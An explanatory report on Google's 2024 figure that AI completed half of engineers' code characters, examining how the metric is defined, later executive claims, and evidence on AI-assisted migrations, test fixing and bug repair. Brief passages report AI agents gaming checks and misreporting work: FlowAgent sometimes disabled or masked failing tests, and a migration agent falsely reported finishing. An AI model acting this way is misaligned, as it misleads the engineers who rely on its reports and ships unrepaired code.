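# Google's 2024 report that AI completed half of its code characters, and how its expectations have fared

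## What did Google report in June 2024, and what did it expect next?

Software engineers write most of their code in an integrated development environment (IDE), a program that combines a text editor with tools for building and testing code. Most Google engineers use an internal IDE called Cider, according to *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025). On June 6, 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk, two senior engineers behind Google's internal tools, reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that AI now completed 50% of the code characters their team counted. They also described the changes they expected over the next five years.

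Satish Chandra was then a principal engineer and Maxim Tabachnyk a senior staff software engineer in Google's Core Systems and Experiences group. Their team runs the software in which Google's engineers spend most of their time, including the IDE, code review, code search and bug management. Chandra led the use of machine learning in that infrastructure, according to the biography for his conference keynote, *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (Chandra, 2025), and had earlier worked at Facebook, Samsung Research, IBM Research and Bell Laboratories. He has since moved to Meta. The two knew what Google had built, but they were not neutral about how well it was going, because they were describing their own products, using data that nobody outside the company can inspect.

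### Code completion and the 2022 baseline

Code completion suggests code as an engineer types. The IDE sends the code around the cursor to a language model, which predicts what comes next, from a few characters to several lines. The prediction appears in gray at the cursor, and the engineer can press Tab to insert it or keep typing to ignore it. For example, an engineer who has typed the first letter of a call to a function named Build may see the rest of the name and its parentheses appear.

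IDEs had a simpler form of this long before language models. Rule-based engines, which hold a map of the whole codebase, could list the names that would be valid at the cursor, usually one word at a time. In July 2022, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) described a system that combined a rule-based engine with a language model. The model had about 500 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. Google's engineers trained it on the company's own code by hiding the rest of a line, and some of the lines after it, and having the model fill the gap. The rule-based engine then checked whether the functions in the model's output existed, whether calls had the right number of arguments, and whether the types matched. In the programming language Go, about 8% of the raw suggestions would not have compiled, and the check removed 80%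 of those. Acceptance of single-line suggestions grew 1.9-fold in the first six weeks in languages with the check, and 1.3-fold in languages without it. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presumed that the difference came from engineers' greater trust in the suggestions.

This system supplied about 3% of new code characters, with 2.6% from single-line suggestions and 0.6% from longer ones. Engineers accepted 25% of the single-line suggestions and 34% of the longer ones. More than 10,000 engineers used the feature over three months, in eight programming languages, and Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared them with a control group. Engineers who saw single-line completions had a 6% shorter coding iteration time, the time between one build or test and the next. The confidence level was 90%, lower than the 95% most studies use. Six weeks after publication, Google withdrew its claim that completion also reduced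 switching between tasks, because the team could not confirm it statistically.

### The figures of June 2024

Two years later, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that engineers accepted 37% of AI suggestions and that these supplied 50% of code characters. Excluding pasted text, engineers were accepting as many characters from AI as they typed by hand. The acceptance rate covers only suggestions that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer was not typing, long enough that the engineer might have read them.

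Engineers passed over roughly five of every eight suggestions they had time to see, yet still got half their characters from the rest. One keystroke can insert a whole line or more, while an ignored suggestion adds no characters to either the AI's total or the engineer's. Since 2022, the AI's share of characters had risen about sixteenfold, but the acceptance rate had risen by half at most, so higher acceptance explains only a small part of the growth. The remainder has to come from showing more suggestions, from longer ones, or from a difference in counting, since Tabachnyk and Nikolov did not specify in 2022 how they treated pasted code.

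Completion was the largest of several features. Another works during code review. At Google, a colleague must approve an engineer's set of edits, called a changelist, before it enters the shared codebase. When the colleague's comments ask for changes, a model drafts an edit to address each one, which the engineer can apply or ignore. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI help now addressed more than 8% of review comments. That was slightly above the 7.5% given in a paper abstract on Google Research's *Maxim Tabachnyk* page. A third feature, Smart Paste, adjusts newly pasted code to fit its surroundings, for instance by renaming a variable. It accounted for about 2% of code in the IDE.

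Google had also released two features for which Chandra and Tabachnyk gave no usage figures. One edits code according to a written instruction, and the other proposes repairs when a build fails. Johnston and Tang (2024) reported on the repair feature in *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, finding that about 34% of the engineers who hit a broken build in a given month applied at least one AI fix. Chandra and Tabachnyk wrote that the deployed features together had a measurable effect on productivity and that engineers now had more time for designing code, but they gave no figures for either claim.

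### Usage logs and the opportunity funnel

Chandra and Tabachnyk credited the growth since 2022 to larger models, better selection of the surrounding code given to the model, interface changes, and training on logs of how engineers had used the features. They did not estimate how much each contributed. Few other companies had comparable logs.

For decades, Google's tools have stored a record of almost everything engineers do to code, including edits, builds, error messages and review comments. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) described DIDACT, a method that turns this record into training examples for a model. Each example has a state (the code file as it stood), an intent (such as a reviewer's comment or a compiler error) and an action (the edit the engineer then made). The model learns to predict the action from the state and the intent.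 It therefore learns from code as it is being written, when suggestions have to be useful, as well as from the finished product.

Logs of the AI features themselves add a second kind of evidence. An accepted suggestion was good enough to keep, a rejected one was unwanted or badly timed, and a correction contains the code the engineer wanted instead. Forte and Revaj trained on negative cases in *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code* (2024). In their data, 28% of pastes needed no follow-up edit, and they kept those cases in the training set so that the model could learn when to suggest nothing.

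Even a small number of user corrections improved one of Google's coding tools. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes work on Transform Code, which edits code from a written instruction. Its model had been trained on polished, reviewed code, and it kept deleting lines that engineers had only half written. Volunteers who rejected a suggestion recorded the edit they would have preferred, and training on 400 of these edits raised the acceptance rate from 55% to 63%. This result came after the 2024 post and concerns a different feature from code completion, but it is the clearest measurement of the mechanism that Chandra and Tabachnyk had described.

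They organized the work around an "opportunity funnel." The top of the funnel is every moment when AI could help, such as a pause in typing or a paste, and the bottom is the help that an engineer uses. Opportunities drop out in between because the model is not confident enough to suggest anything, the suggestion is late or poor, or the engineer never notices it.

Forte and Revaj published figures for Smart Paste from about 40,000 engineers. Of every 1,000 pastes, the model produced a sufficiently confident suggestion for 484. About 163 of those suggestions stayed on screen for more than half a second, and engineers accepted 69. Many pastes need no change, so some of those without a suggestion were no loss. The drop from 484 to 163 is more surprising, and it had little to do with the quality of the model. In an early trial, about 27% of suggestions vanished within half a second because the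 engineer had moved the cursor or done something else. The team then kept suggestions on screen through simple cursor movements for a second and a half, and the acceptance rate rose by about 15%.

Many AI suggestions in code review also went unused. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) found that code authors opened only about 20% of the edits the model drafted in the trial version. A more prominent button doubled that to about 40%. The model drafted edits for around half of all relevant comments, and code authors applied 40% to 50% of the drafts they opened, so about 8 to 10 of every 100 relevant comments ended in an AI edit. The losses at each stage show why the final percentages look so low beside the 50% for completion, and why Google's engineers spent as much effort on buttons and timing as on models.

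### The expectations for 2029

Chandra and Tabachnyk introduced their post as a discussion of changes they expected "in the coming 5 years", which sets the horizon at June 2029. Frömmgen and Tabachnyk, in *AI for software development at Google*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, used the same five-year frame. The post has no numbered list of forecasts. Its closing section contains four expectations, which look like this once they are in a form that evidence could support or undermine:

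1. The next benefits will come from AI help with testing, understanding and maintaining code, more than from further improvement in generating it.
2. Natural language will become the interface through which engineers request work on software and look up information, inside the IDE.
3. AI systems will automate larger tasks, from diagnosing an issue to landing a fix, meaning that the corrected code enters the shared codebase.
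4. The field will need common benchmarks for a wider range of work, such as code migrations (changing existing code across a large codebase to fit, say, a new interface) and production debugging (tracing faults in software that is already in use).

The two engineers committed themselves more firmly to some of these than to others. Only the first is an explicit forecast: they wrote that they "expect" the next wave of benefits to come from the wider activities, and they singled out maintenance as especially interesting for large companies. They still saw room to improve code generation. They did not specify a unit for "benefits", so a reader in 2029 could judge the forecast differently depending on whether they count hours saved, tasks completed or money.

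The post presents the second and third expectations as trends already visible across the industry. Engineers were starting to use ordinary language to work with their tools, and larger-scale automation had "begun to show initial evidence of feasibility" because of agents. In these systems, a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Both statements literally describe 2024, but they count as expectations because the post places them in a five-year frame and because Chandra and Tabachnyk called them the next generation of capabilities.

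The post doesn't specify how much a human would still do if the third expectation were fully met. Tabachnyk and colleagues later gave a more usable scale with three milestones. In the first, AI speeds up engineers on some tasks, as code completion does. In the second, AI carries out individual tasks under human supervision. In the third, AI handles all of development, from a signal that something needs changing to safe release, still under human supervision. They gave no dates for the milestones.

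The fourth item is closer to a request than a prediction. Existing benchmarks mostly tested code generation, as HumanEval does with short programming exercises. Chandra and Tabachnyk acknowledged SWE-bench, a benchmark for resolving bugs, and asked practitioners and researchers to produce more benchmarks for other software engineering tasks. We can check whether those benchmarks now exist, but the field's need for them is a matter of judgment.

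Two lessons that Google's team drew from its own experience also bear on the future. The first was that, as AI makes more suggestions, the author of the code increasingly becomes its reviewer. If that continues, checking AI output should take up a growing part of an engineer's day, and the time this takes should limit how much the output is worth. The team managed this trade-off by setting targets for the acceptance rate. The second lesson was that experiments "failed to scale" when users had to remember to trigger a feature. The successful features showed engineers a suggestion they could accept with one key or click.

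This second lesson is hard to reconcile with the expectation about natural language. Completion starts by itself, but engineers have to initiate written requests. Transform Code, for instance, does nothing until an engineer opens it and types an instruction such as "add tests". If features that depend on the user's initiative cannot spread, natural language should have trouble becoming the main interface. Chandra and Tabachnyk did not discuss this conflict. It might disappear if the IDE offered the prompt at the right moment, or if AI's work on request became valuable enough that engineers didn't need reminding.

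The post contains no numerical targets for 2029 and nothing about jobs, including hiring, layoffs or the number of engineers Google would need. Chandra and Tabachnyk also did not predict how far the 50% would rise. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. That figure can't be used to test the expectations above, because the main forecast was that the next gains would come from elsewhere.

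## What does the 50% figure count, and how do Google's later figures compare?

The 50% is a share of the characters that engineers added in Google's internal IDE, either by typing them or by accepting a code completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk gave the formula in a footnote to their post:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The formula leaves out pasted characters. Suppose an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the AI and pastes 600 from another file. The AI's share under the formula is 50%, although it supplied only a quarter of the new text. The formula also leaves out existing code, so the figure doesn't mean that AI wrote half of Google's software.

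### What the formula misses

As worded, the formula counts a suggestion when the engineer accepts it, whatever happens to the code afterwards. An engineer might accept a 60-character line, delete 50 of those characters and type 50 others in their place. The formula would put the AI's share at 55% (60 of 110 characters), but only 10 of the 60 characters left on the screen came from the AI. The formula can also understate the AI's share, because engineers delete plenty of what they type themselves. Chandra and Tabachnyk published nothing on how much accepted code remains when the engineer submits it, so we can't tell which error is larger.

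Characters are also a poor measure of effort. The function name ComputeAnnualBalance has 20 characters, but an engineer who has decided to call that function has already done the thinking. A bug that takes a day to find may need a one-character fix, and that character counts the same as any letter in a long name. Completion works by prediction, so it should do best on predictable text, and the half of the characters that the AI completed was probably the easier half to write.

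We also don't know how much typing the AI saved compared with older tools. Rule-based engines could already finish a name like that one, and Chandra and Tabachnyk didn't say whether the formula counts such completions as typed characters or leaves them out.

Engineers also spend time discussing designs, searching documentation and reviewing colleagues' changes, none of which adds characters in the editor. If AI halved the typing in a job that consists mostly of reading and deciding, the job would take only slightly less time. In their 2026 paper, Tabachnyk and colleagues called the AI's share a "proxy" for productivity and studied productivity itself separately.

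Google's team calls this share the fraction of code written by machine learning (FCML). A team could raise FCML just by showing engineers more and longer suggestions, but this would constantly interrupt them, so Google's team tried to keep the acceptance rate steady while raising FCML.

### Counting pasted code

The 2026 paper also changed the formula by including pasted characters in the denominator, as long as the paste is under 1,000 characters and isn't a whole file. By this definition, code completion supplied 28.7% of characters over four weeks in March 2025. Without pastes, as in the 2024 formula, the share for the same period was 70.6%. Engineers accepted 45% of suggestions, up from 37% in 2024, and the average accepted suggestion added 62 characters.

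We can calculate how much engineers paste from the two percentages. For every 100 AI characters they accepted, engineers typed about 42, since AI characters made up 70.6% of the roughly 142 accepted or typed. They also pasted about 207, since AI's share falls to 28.7% of a total of roughly 348 when pastes are included. Pasting was the largest source of new characters, at 59% of the total, and engineers pasted about five characters for every one they typed.

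Google has published no comparable breakdown for 2024. If pastes also made up 59% of characters that year, including them in the total would have lowered the 50% figure to about 20%. The June 2024 column in the table is an illustration based on that assumption, and only its 50% figure comes from Google.

| | March 2025 | June 2024 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI characters | 100 | 100 |
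| Typed characters | 42 | 100 |
| Pasted characters | 207 | 292 |
| AI share without pastes | 70.6% | 50% |
| AI share with pastes | 28.7% | about 20% |

The 20% depends on the assumption, and would fall to about 14% if engineers in 2024 also pasted five characters for every one they typed.

Which version is better depends on the question. Leaving out pastes makes sense for measuring how much typing completion replaces, because an engineer who copies code isn't typing it. Pastes should count if the question is where the text in new code came from, but even then the answer is unclear. An engineer who copies a function out of a chatbot adds to the pasted characters, although an AI wrote it, and an engineer who moves a block of code down the page adds to them without producing anything new. Still, the 28.7% is closer to what most people would understand by "written by AI". Tabachnyk and colleagues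 made it their main figure, although 70.6% would have sounded more impressive.

### Why completion's share kept growing

Under the 2024 formula, the share of code characters completed by AI rose from 50% to 70.6% in about nine months. Engineers went from accepting one AI character for each one they typed to accepting 2.4 by March 2025. Tabachnyk and colleagues had moved to a larger model, but they measured the effects of two other changes: faster delivery of suggestions and better selection of the context given to the model.

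Larger models write better suggestions but take longer, and every keystroke changes the text the model must continue. By the time a suggestion for "B" is ready, the engineer may have typed "Bu". Querying the model again means another wait, and the new suggestion may differ, so Build() on the screen might change to Bundle(). Fast typists also sent bursts of requests that slowed the service for everyone else.

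Google's engineers dealt with this by storing recent suggestions in a cache. If the cache holds "Build()" and the engineer has typed "Bu", the system can offer the remaining "ild()" without waiting for the model. When several stored suggestions fit, it uses the oldest, which keeps the text on the screen stable. When none fits, it sends the model a new request, which waits if two are already running.

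The cache could answer 35% of requests. The median wait fell by 9%, the acceptance rate rose by 17%, and FCML rose by 41% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to about 14%). The higher acceptance rate alone can't explain a 41% rise in AI code. Much of the remainder presumably came from suggestions that now reached the screen in time. Tabachnyk and colleagues called the combination unusual, since engineers normally accept a smaller share of suggestions when a tool shows more of them. They gave no group sizes or duration for this result.

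The other change was to the code that the system sends to the model with each request. To limit cost and delay, the team capped this input at about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the system includes only selected code. It starts with the engineer's latest edits in all open files. It then adds passages that share words with the code around the cursor. For example, it matches ComputeAnnualBalance with a variable called annual_balance. Each passage includes the headings of the function or class that contains it, to show where it belongs.

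The team tested this in a two-week experiment that randomly assigned engineers to the old or the new version, with more than 2,500 in each group. The acceptance rate rose by 5% and FCML by 11%. The longer input also slowed the model, so FCML rose even though the median wait grew by 46% and engineers saw 5% fewer suggestions.

The cache produced the larger of the two gains without improving what the model could write. A rising share is therefore weak evidence that AI is writing harder code, because the share can rise when the same suggestions arrive a fraction of a second earlier.

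These results also give a rough check on the 2024 illustration. If both improvements came after June 2024 and their effects multiplied, the share with pasted characters counted in the total was about 18% before them, close to the 20% in the table. But Tabachnyk and colleagues didn't say when the experiments took place, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### The company-wide figures

In October 2024, less than five months after the post, Google's chief executive told investors that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI", and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it (Pichai, 2024). That is about half the figure in the post.

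Google's executives have since updated the number several times, and their wording has changed. In the April 2025 earnings call of Google's parent company, Alphabet (*2025 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2025), Pichai recalled the earlier figure as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and said the number was now "well over 30%". That autumn, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, spoke of "nearly half of all code generated by AI". Three months later, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), she attributed about 50% of Google's code to "agents, coding agents", with engineers reviewing the result.

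In April 2026, Pichai announced in a blog post that AI now generated 75% of Google's new code and that engineers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Capacity (2026), reporting on his conference speech that month, gave the figure as "nearly 75%". Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), like The Decoder, presented 25%, 50% and 75% as a single series.

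The four earnings-call figures may not form a single series, because none of the remarks defines "code" or "generated", or explains how Google treats pasted text. The April 2025 wording is especially loose, since code that "involves" accepted suggestions could mean only the accepted characters or every changelist that contains at least one of them. Under the second reading, a 1,000-line changelist with a single AI-written line would count in full. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that the share of employees who accept AI-suggested code had passed 30%, which is probably a mistake, since Pichai spoke of a percentage of code.

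The missing definition also means that the 50% figure from June 2024 and the 25% figure from October need not conflict. Chandra and Tabachnyk described characters typed and accepted in one editor, while Pichai described all new code at Google, which could include pasted text, code written in other editors, and code produced by automated tools. Each of these would increase the total without increasing the amount that came from completion.

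Pasted text alone might account for most of the gap. With pastes counted, completion's share would have been about 20% in June 2024, by the illustration above, and it was 28.7% in March 2025. Pichai's "more than a quarter" falls between those two figures in both date and value. "Well over 30%" in April 2025 is a little above 28.7%, which would make sense if the company-wide figure also covered other AI features, such as edits from written instructions. The early company-wide figures could plausibly have been based on something like the paste-inclusive FCML. However, this is an inference from numbers that happen to fit, and Pichai's phrase "checked in" counts against it, because checked-in code has entered the shared codebase, whereas FCML measures what engineers do in the editor beforehand.

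The later figures are harder to connect to FCML. Accepted characters are easy to count with code completion, but a coding agent can edit a dozen files on its own before an engineer reviews the result. Google may have extended its count to cover such work or switched to a different one, and it's unclear from the announcements which. Ashkenazi's "nearly half" generated by AI and "about 50%" written by agents sound like the same measurement taken one quarter apart, but taken literally, the later figure would exclude everything engineers accepted through code completion.

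Even if the definition stayed constant, the rise from 25% to 75% would be hard to interpret. AI would have gone from producing one line for every three from other sources to producing three for every one, a ninefold increase in the ratio. Engineers might be writing far less code by hand, or they might be writing as much as before while agents add a great deal more. The percentage would be the same in both cases, though they would be very different changes in how Google builds software.

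### Pichai calls the percentage "meaningless"

In October 2026 the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked Pichai to update the 25% figure, but he declined. He said the number was now "like meaningless" because "every part of code we now touch is influenced by AI deeply", as quoted in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026). Pichai said Google had moved to newer measures and mentioned how often it has to withdraw submitted code. The remark drew some attention as a reversal, and Fraga (2026) made it the headline of *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* on October 22, six months after the 75% figure.

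Pichai has a point. A share is most informative in the middle of its range, because near 100% it barely moves, however much the work behind it changes. It also becomes harder to credit code to either a human or AI. If an agent drafts a function, an engineer rewrites half of it and code completion fills in the rest, the split depends on the counting rule.

But "influenced by AI" is a much broader category than "generated by AI", the phrase Google had used with investors. Engineers can still type a good part of the code even when AI influences nearly all of it. Pichai's reason explains why a share of influenced code would be useless, but not why Google could no longer count generated characters, as its researchers had done in March 2025, both with and without pastes.

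The remark leaves the public series without a value after April 2026 and without a definition that would let an outsider extend it. The safest comparison over time is still between June 2024 and March 2025, when completion's share rose from 50% to 70.6% by the same formula. The 50% of June 2024 and the 75% of April 2026 are harder to compare, because they have different denominators and probably include different kinds of AI in the numerator. AI's share could therefore have grown by much more than the half that these two figures suggest for those almost two years.

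## Has AI taken on the wider engineering work that the authors expected?

In 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk expected the next benefits to come from testing, understanding and maintaining code. The evidence from Google is strongest for maintenance, and most of it concerns code migrations.

### How an AI-assisted migration works

Google Ads identified users, merchants and campaigns by numbers stored in 32 bits, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. These numbers were going to run out, so engineers had to widen the identifiers to 64 bits in a codebase of more than 500 million lines. Finding all the code that depends on an identifier is much harder than changing its definition. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, give the example of a line that reads an identifier's first bit by shifting the number 31 places. After the migration it has to shift 63 places,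 but the compiler accepts the old line without warning. Google's engineers had once taken about two years to migrate a single identifier by hand.

Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, describe how a language model helps. Chandra and Tabachnyk are among the paper's authors, so the two forecasters were also helping to produce the evidence. The process has four steps:

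1. An engineer picks an identifier. Kythe, Google's index of how pieces of code refer to each other, lists every place that uses it, then every place that uses those places. Filters remove the irrelevant ones, and the engineer sorts out the ambiguous ones.
2. A version of Gemini trained on Google's code receives the files, the lines that probably need changing and a short instruction, such as that the identifier should have a 64-bit type. It can also edit other lines if the change requires it.
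3. The system compiles the edited files and runs their tests. If something fails, the model receives the error message and tries to repair its edit.
4. The engineer checks the result, corrects it and sends it in pieces to the teams that own the code. Those teams review it and release it gradually.

Nikolov and colleagues counted a migration as a success if AI at least halved the total time, including search, review and release. The engineers who widened the identifiers estimated that they had met this standard. AI wrote 80% of the modifications in the submitted changes, although in most cases a human had to undo some of its edits.

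Two other migrations also went well. In one, a group of teams moved 5,359 test files to a newer testing library in three months and kept about 87% of the AI's code unchanged. In the other, which replaced an old library for handling dates and times, technical leads estimated a saving of 89% on small groups of files. Large groups remained difficult because many files depended on each other and had to be changed in the right order.

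These are estimates by people who worked on the projects, without a control group, and the size of the saving is uncertain. Nikolov and colleagues wrote that the identifier migration would have taken hundreds of engineer-years by hand. But Ziftci and colleagues report that three developers did 39 such migrations in twelve months, which is at most three engineer-years. If AI halved the time, the same work by hand would have taken about six engineer-years. The larger estimate may include identifiers that the three developers hadn't reached, or the time of reviewers and other teams, but the papers don't explain the difference.

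Human review limited the speed of the test-library migration, because Google held back AI-written changes so that reviewers could keep up. This fits the 2024 observation that code authors were becoming reviewers. Some migration work also has little to do with rewriting code. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) describes Google's project to make its software run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. The project's 38,156 commits (recorded code changes) included work on machine quotas, monitoring dashboards and security policies.

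### The migration that went six times faster

In April 2026, Pichai said that agents and engineers had finished a complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor called such claims "pretty impossible to fact-check." But two weeks later, *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) identified the migration and pointed to a technical paper, so we can check at least part of the claim.

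The project moves Google's machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, another framework for building them. A TensorFlow layer stores its own changing values, but in JAX the programmer has to pass them in and out explicitly, so a line-by-line translation doesn't work. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent often lost track of large models and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

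They divided the job among three kinds of agent. A planner maps the dependencies and breaks the migration into small steps, an orchestrator hands out a few steps at a time, and a coder writes, builds and tests the code. The agents also receive "playbooks", written instructions that include examples from earlier migrations.

The team tested the system on six YouTube models, using a checklist of parts that each migrated model should contain. The full system satisfied 78% of the items on average, compared with 40% for a single agent without the special instructions. On one of the two largest models, the scores were 65% and 9%. The checklist measures whether parts are present, not whether they work correctly.

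The speed claim is based on two other measurements. One model took an expert about 16 hours to migrate by hand, and about 2 hours to review and fix after the AI had done the first version, a speedup of 8 times. For a larger model, the time fell from 32 hours to 5, a speedup of 6.4 times. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times, because there was little manual work to save and someone still had to read the AI's code.

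Two models are a small sample for a project with thousands. The timings stop when the model can be trained at equal quality, so they exclude release and any faults that appear later. Many of the migrated models weren't yet in use when the paper appeared. The timings also exclude the work of building the system. The team wrote one playbook from two YouTube models that humans had already migrated, and it's unclear whether these were the two it timed. If they were, the agents had instructions derived from the correct answers. In one respect the timings understate what the AI system did, since it wrote unit tests and the human experts didn't.

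The choice of baseline also makes the gain look larger. Pichai compared the result with what was possible a year earlier "with engineers alone", according to Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, but Google's engineers already had AI tools by early 2025. If those older tools would have halved the time for this migration too, the improvement over the year was closer to threefold. That would still be a large gain, and the 6.4 and 8 are measured times, unlike most of the earlier migration results.

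### Testing and code understanding

Google's largest published trial of AI in software testing involved FlowAgent, a tool that Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) describe in *Catching Developers in the Flow*. When an engineer prepares a change, Google runs every test that it might affect. If one fails, FlowAgent starts automatically. It spends up to 30 minutes reading the error, searching and editing the code, and rerunning the tests. The engineer then sees a proposed fix beside the error message.

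Three experienced developers judged its fixes for 195 failures and found 67% correct. Google switched it on across the company in October 2025, with these results:

| Stage | Code changes |
|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 |
| It found a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 |
| The engineer was shown the fix | 295,508 |
| The engineer opened it | 65,069 |
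| The engineer applied it | 28,554 |

Engineers applied about 10% of the fixes they were shown, or one for every 90 changes with failing tests. FlowAgent skipped most failures by design, including those in very large changes and in changes made by automated tools. In production it found a passing fix in 54% of its attempts, so the trial's 67% was probably too high.

Speed was another problem. Half of the successful fixes took longer than 9.85 minutes, and Google discarded 126,310 fixes because the engineer had already edited or submitted the change. The number of fixes applied somewhat understates the benefit because some engineers read the fix and typed it in themselves, including one who said the editor was already open on another monitor.

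A fix can also pass the tests without repairing anything. FlowAgent sometimes disabled the failing test, or wrapped it in code that hid the error. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a check for this, because such suggestions reduce users' trust in the tool.

Explaining a failure seems to be easier than repairing it. Auto-Diagnose reads the logs of failed integration tests, which check whether several components work together, and suggests the cause. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was right in 90% of 71 real failures, and Google has since used it on 52,635 failing tests. Of these results, this one is also the closest to code understanding, but neither study measured whether AI helps an engineer learn an unfamiliar codebase, so the evidence for that part of the forecast is thin.

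### Natural language and the need to ask

The clearest figures on natural-language instructions come from Transform Code. Tabachnyk and colleagues found that engineers' instructions to it averaged 37 characters, and that engineers accepted 68% of the resulting edits, compared with 45% for code completion. Some difference is to be expected, because engineers ask for these edits, while code completion has to predict what they want.

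Weekly users doubled in three months and weekly prompts rose 3.5-fold, so the average user was also prompting more often. In their productivity study's data, about 36,000 developers had adopted the feature during 2024 and 18,000 had not. The feature had therefore spread widely even though users have to start it themselves. The lesson in 2024 had been that experiments failed to scale when users had to remember to use them.

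An experiment suggests that the obstacle was indeed remembering to ask for an edit. For a month, Google showed some engineers a floating button whenever they selected code, to remind them that they could ask, while a control group had only a menu item and a keyboard shortcut. Each group had more than 10,000 people. The button raised the number of prompts by 40% and the number of people who sent at least one by 64%. The average user in the button group therefore sent about 15% fewer prompts, which suggests that the button mostly attracted occasional users.

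I would therefore narrow the 2024 lesson rather than drop it.

Engineers will start a tool themselves if they see it at the right moment, or if the result is worth the effort. Coding agents may be worth the effort, because one request can replace hours of work. In April 2026, Pichai described Google's work as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents, but he gave no usage figures. Transform Code users averaged 11 prompts per week, or about two per working day, so natural language was still far from the main way to edit code when Google measured this.

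### From issue to fix

The third expectation was that AI would automate larger tasks, from diagnosing an issue to landing a fix. Google first tested this with Passerine, an agent that receives a bug report and tries to repair the code. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave it 178 bugs that Google's engineers had already fixed and let it try each one 20 times.

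At least one attempt passed the tests for 73% of bugs reported by automated tools and 25.6% of bugs reported by people. When the team compared the patches with the engineers' own fixes, the rates fell to 43% and 17.9%. Automated reports are easier because they usually explain how to reproduce the fault. The evaluation left out bugs that needed long fixes or came with screenshots, so a random bug at Google would have been harder.

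Making twenty attempts helps little if an engineer has to find the good one. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) measured single attempts with a newer model on 174 bugs reported by people, and only 11% passed. They then added two filters, one that predicts from the bug report whether the agent can fix the bug and another that judges the finished patch. Of the patches that got through both, 35% were successful, or 53% with stricter settings that let fewer bugs through. The filters spare engineers many bad patches, though they don't make the agent better at repairing bugs.

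AI can also help by writing the missing test. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, built an agent that turns a bug report into a test that fails while the bug is present. It produced a plausible test for 28% of 80 bugs, compared with 10% for an earlier method. All three bug studies used models that are now old, so today's agents would probably do better.

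Tabachnyk and colleagues placed code completion and Transform Code in the first of their three milestones, in which AI speeds up engineers on some tasks. Google has since reached the second milestone for certain kinds of work, with AI carrying out individual tasks under human supervision. The TensorFlow agents do most of a migration before an expert takes over, and FlowAgent starts with a failing test and produces a finished proposal. Google also describes agents that upgrade the AI models behind its products "in hours instead of months". These tasks all have a clear goal and a fairly quick way to check the result.

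The third milestone is much more demanding. In Tabachnyk and colleagues' example, AI notices a problem in running software, writes the change, releases it safely and measures whether it worked, consulting humans where necessary. None of the systems above does all of this. Google DeepMind found in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which also suggests that Google hasn't reached this milestone.

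### The benchmarks that followed

SWE-bench, the benchmark that Chandra and Tabachnyk mentioned in 2024, contains 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Cambronero and colleagues report that by September 2025 the best agent had solved 75.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers judged solvable. That score is more than a year old, and current models are much stronger.

Even so, the gap between 75% there and 11% on Google's own bugs is large. The agents, models and bugs all differed. Rondon and colleagues found that about 60% of SWE-bench reports contained at least two terms that looked like names from the code, compared with only 18% at Google. Such names show an agent where to search. Google's fixes also touched more files and involved several programming languages.

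Benchmarks for wider engineering work have appeared since 2024. SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs. FreshBrew answers the request for migration benchmarks, and it guards against agents that delete tests in order to pass. SWE-EVO tests longer-term changes to whole projects, and Nikolov and colleagues report that models do much worse on it than on SWE-bench. It is less clear whether a benchmark exists for production debugging. The FlowAgent paper by Ziftci and colleagues lists none, but that paper is about repairing code before release, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists.

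Google's most realistic tests, including the bugs used for Passerine and FlowAgent, remain internal, so outsiders can't run them. Public benchmarks tend to reward code that passes tests, which can be misleading, as FlowAgent's disabled tests show. In a July 2026 talk, *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, Benoit Schillings, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, similarly argued that producing the right output is only a small part of software engineering. Schillings (2026) proposed open-ended problems, such as writing the best possible program for compressing text.

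### Maintenance compared with code generation

The forecast looks right for maintenance. Halving the time for a migration that had stalled for years is a more direct benefit than completing a larger share of characters, some of which engineers would have typed in seconds. AI has helped less with testing so far, with FlowAgent's fixes reaching about 1% of the changes that had failing tests.

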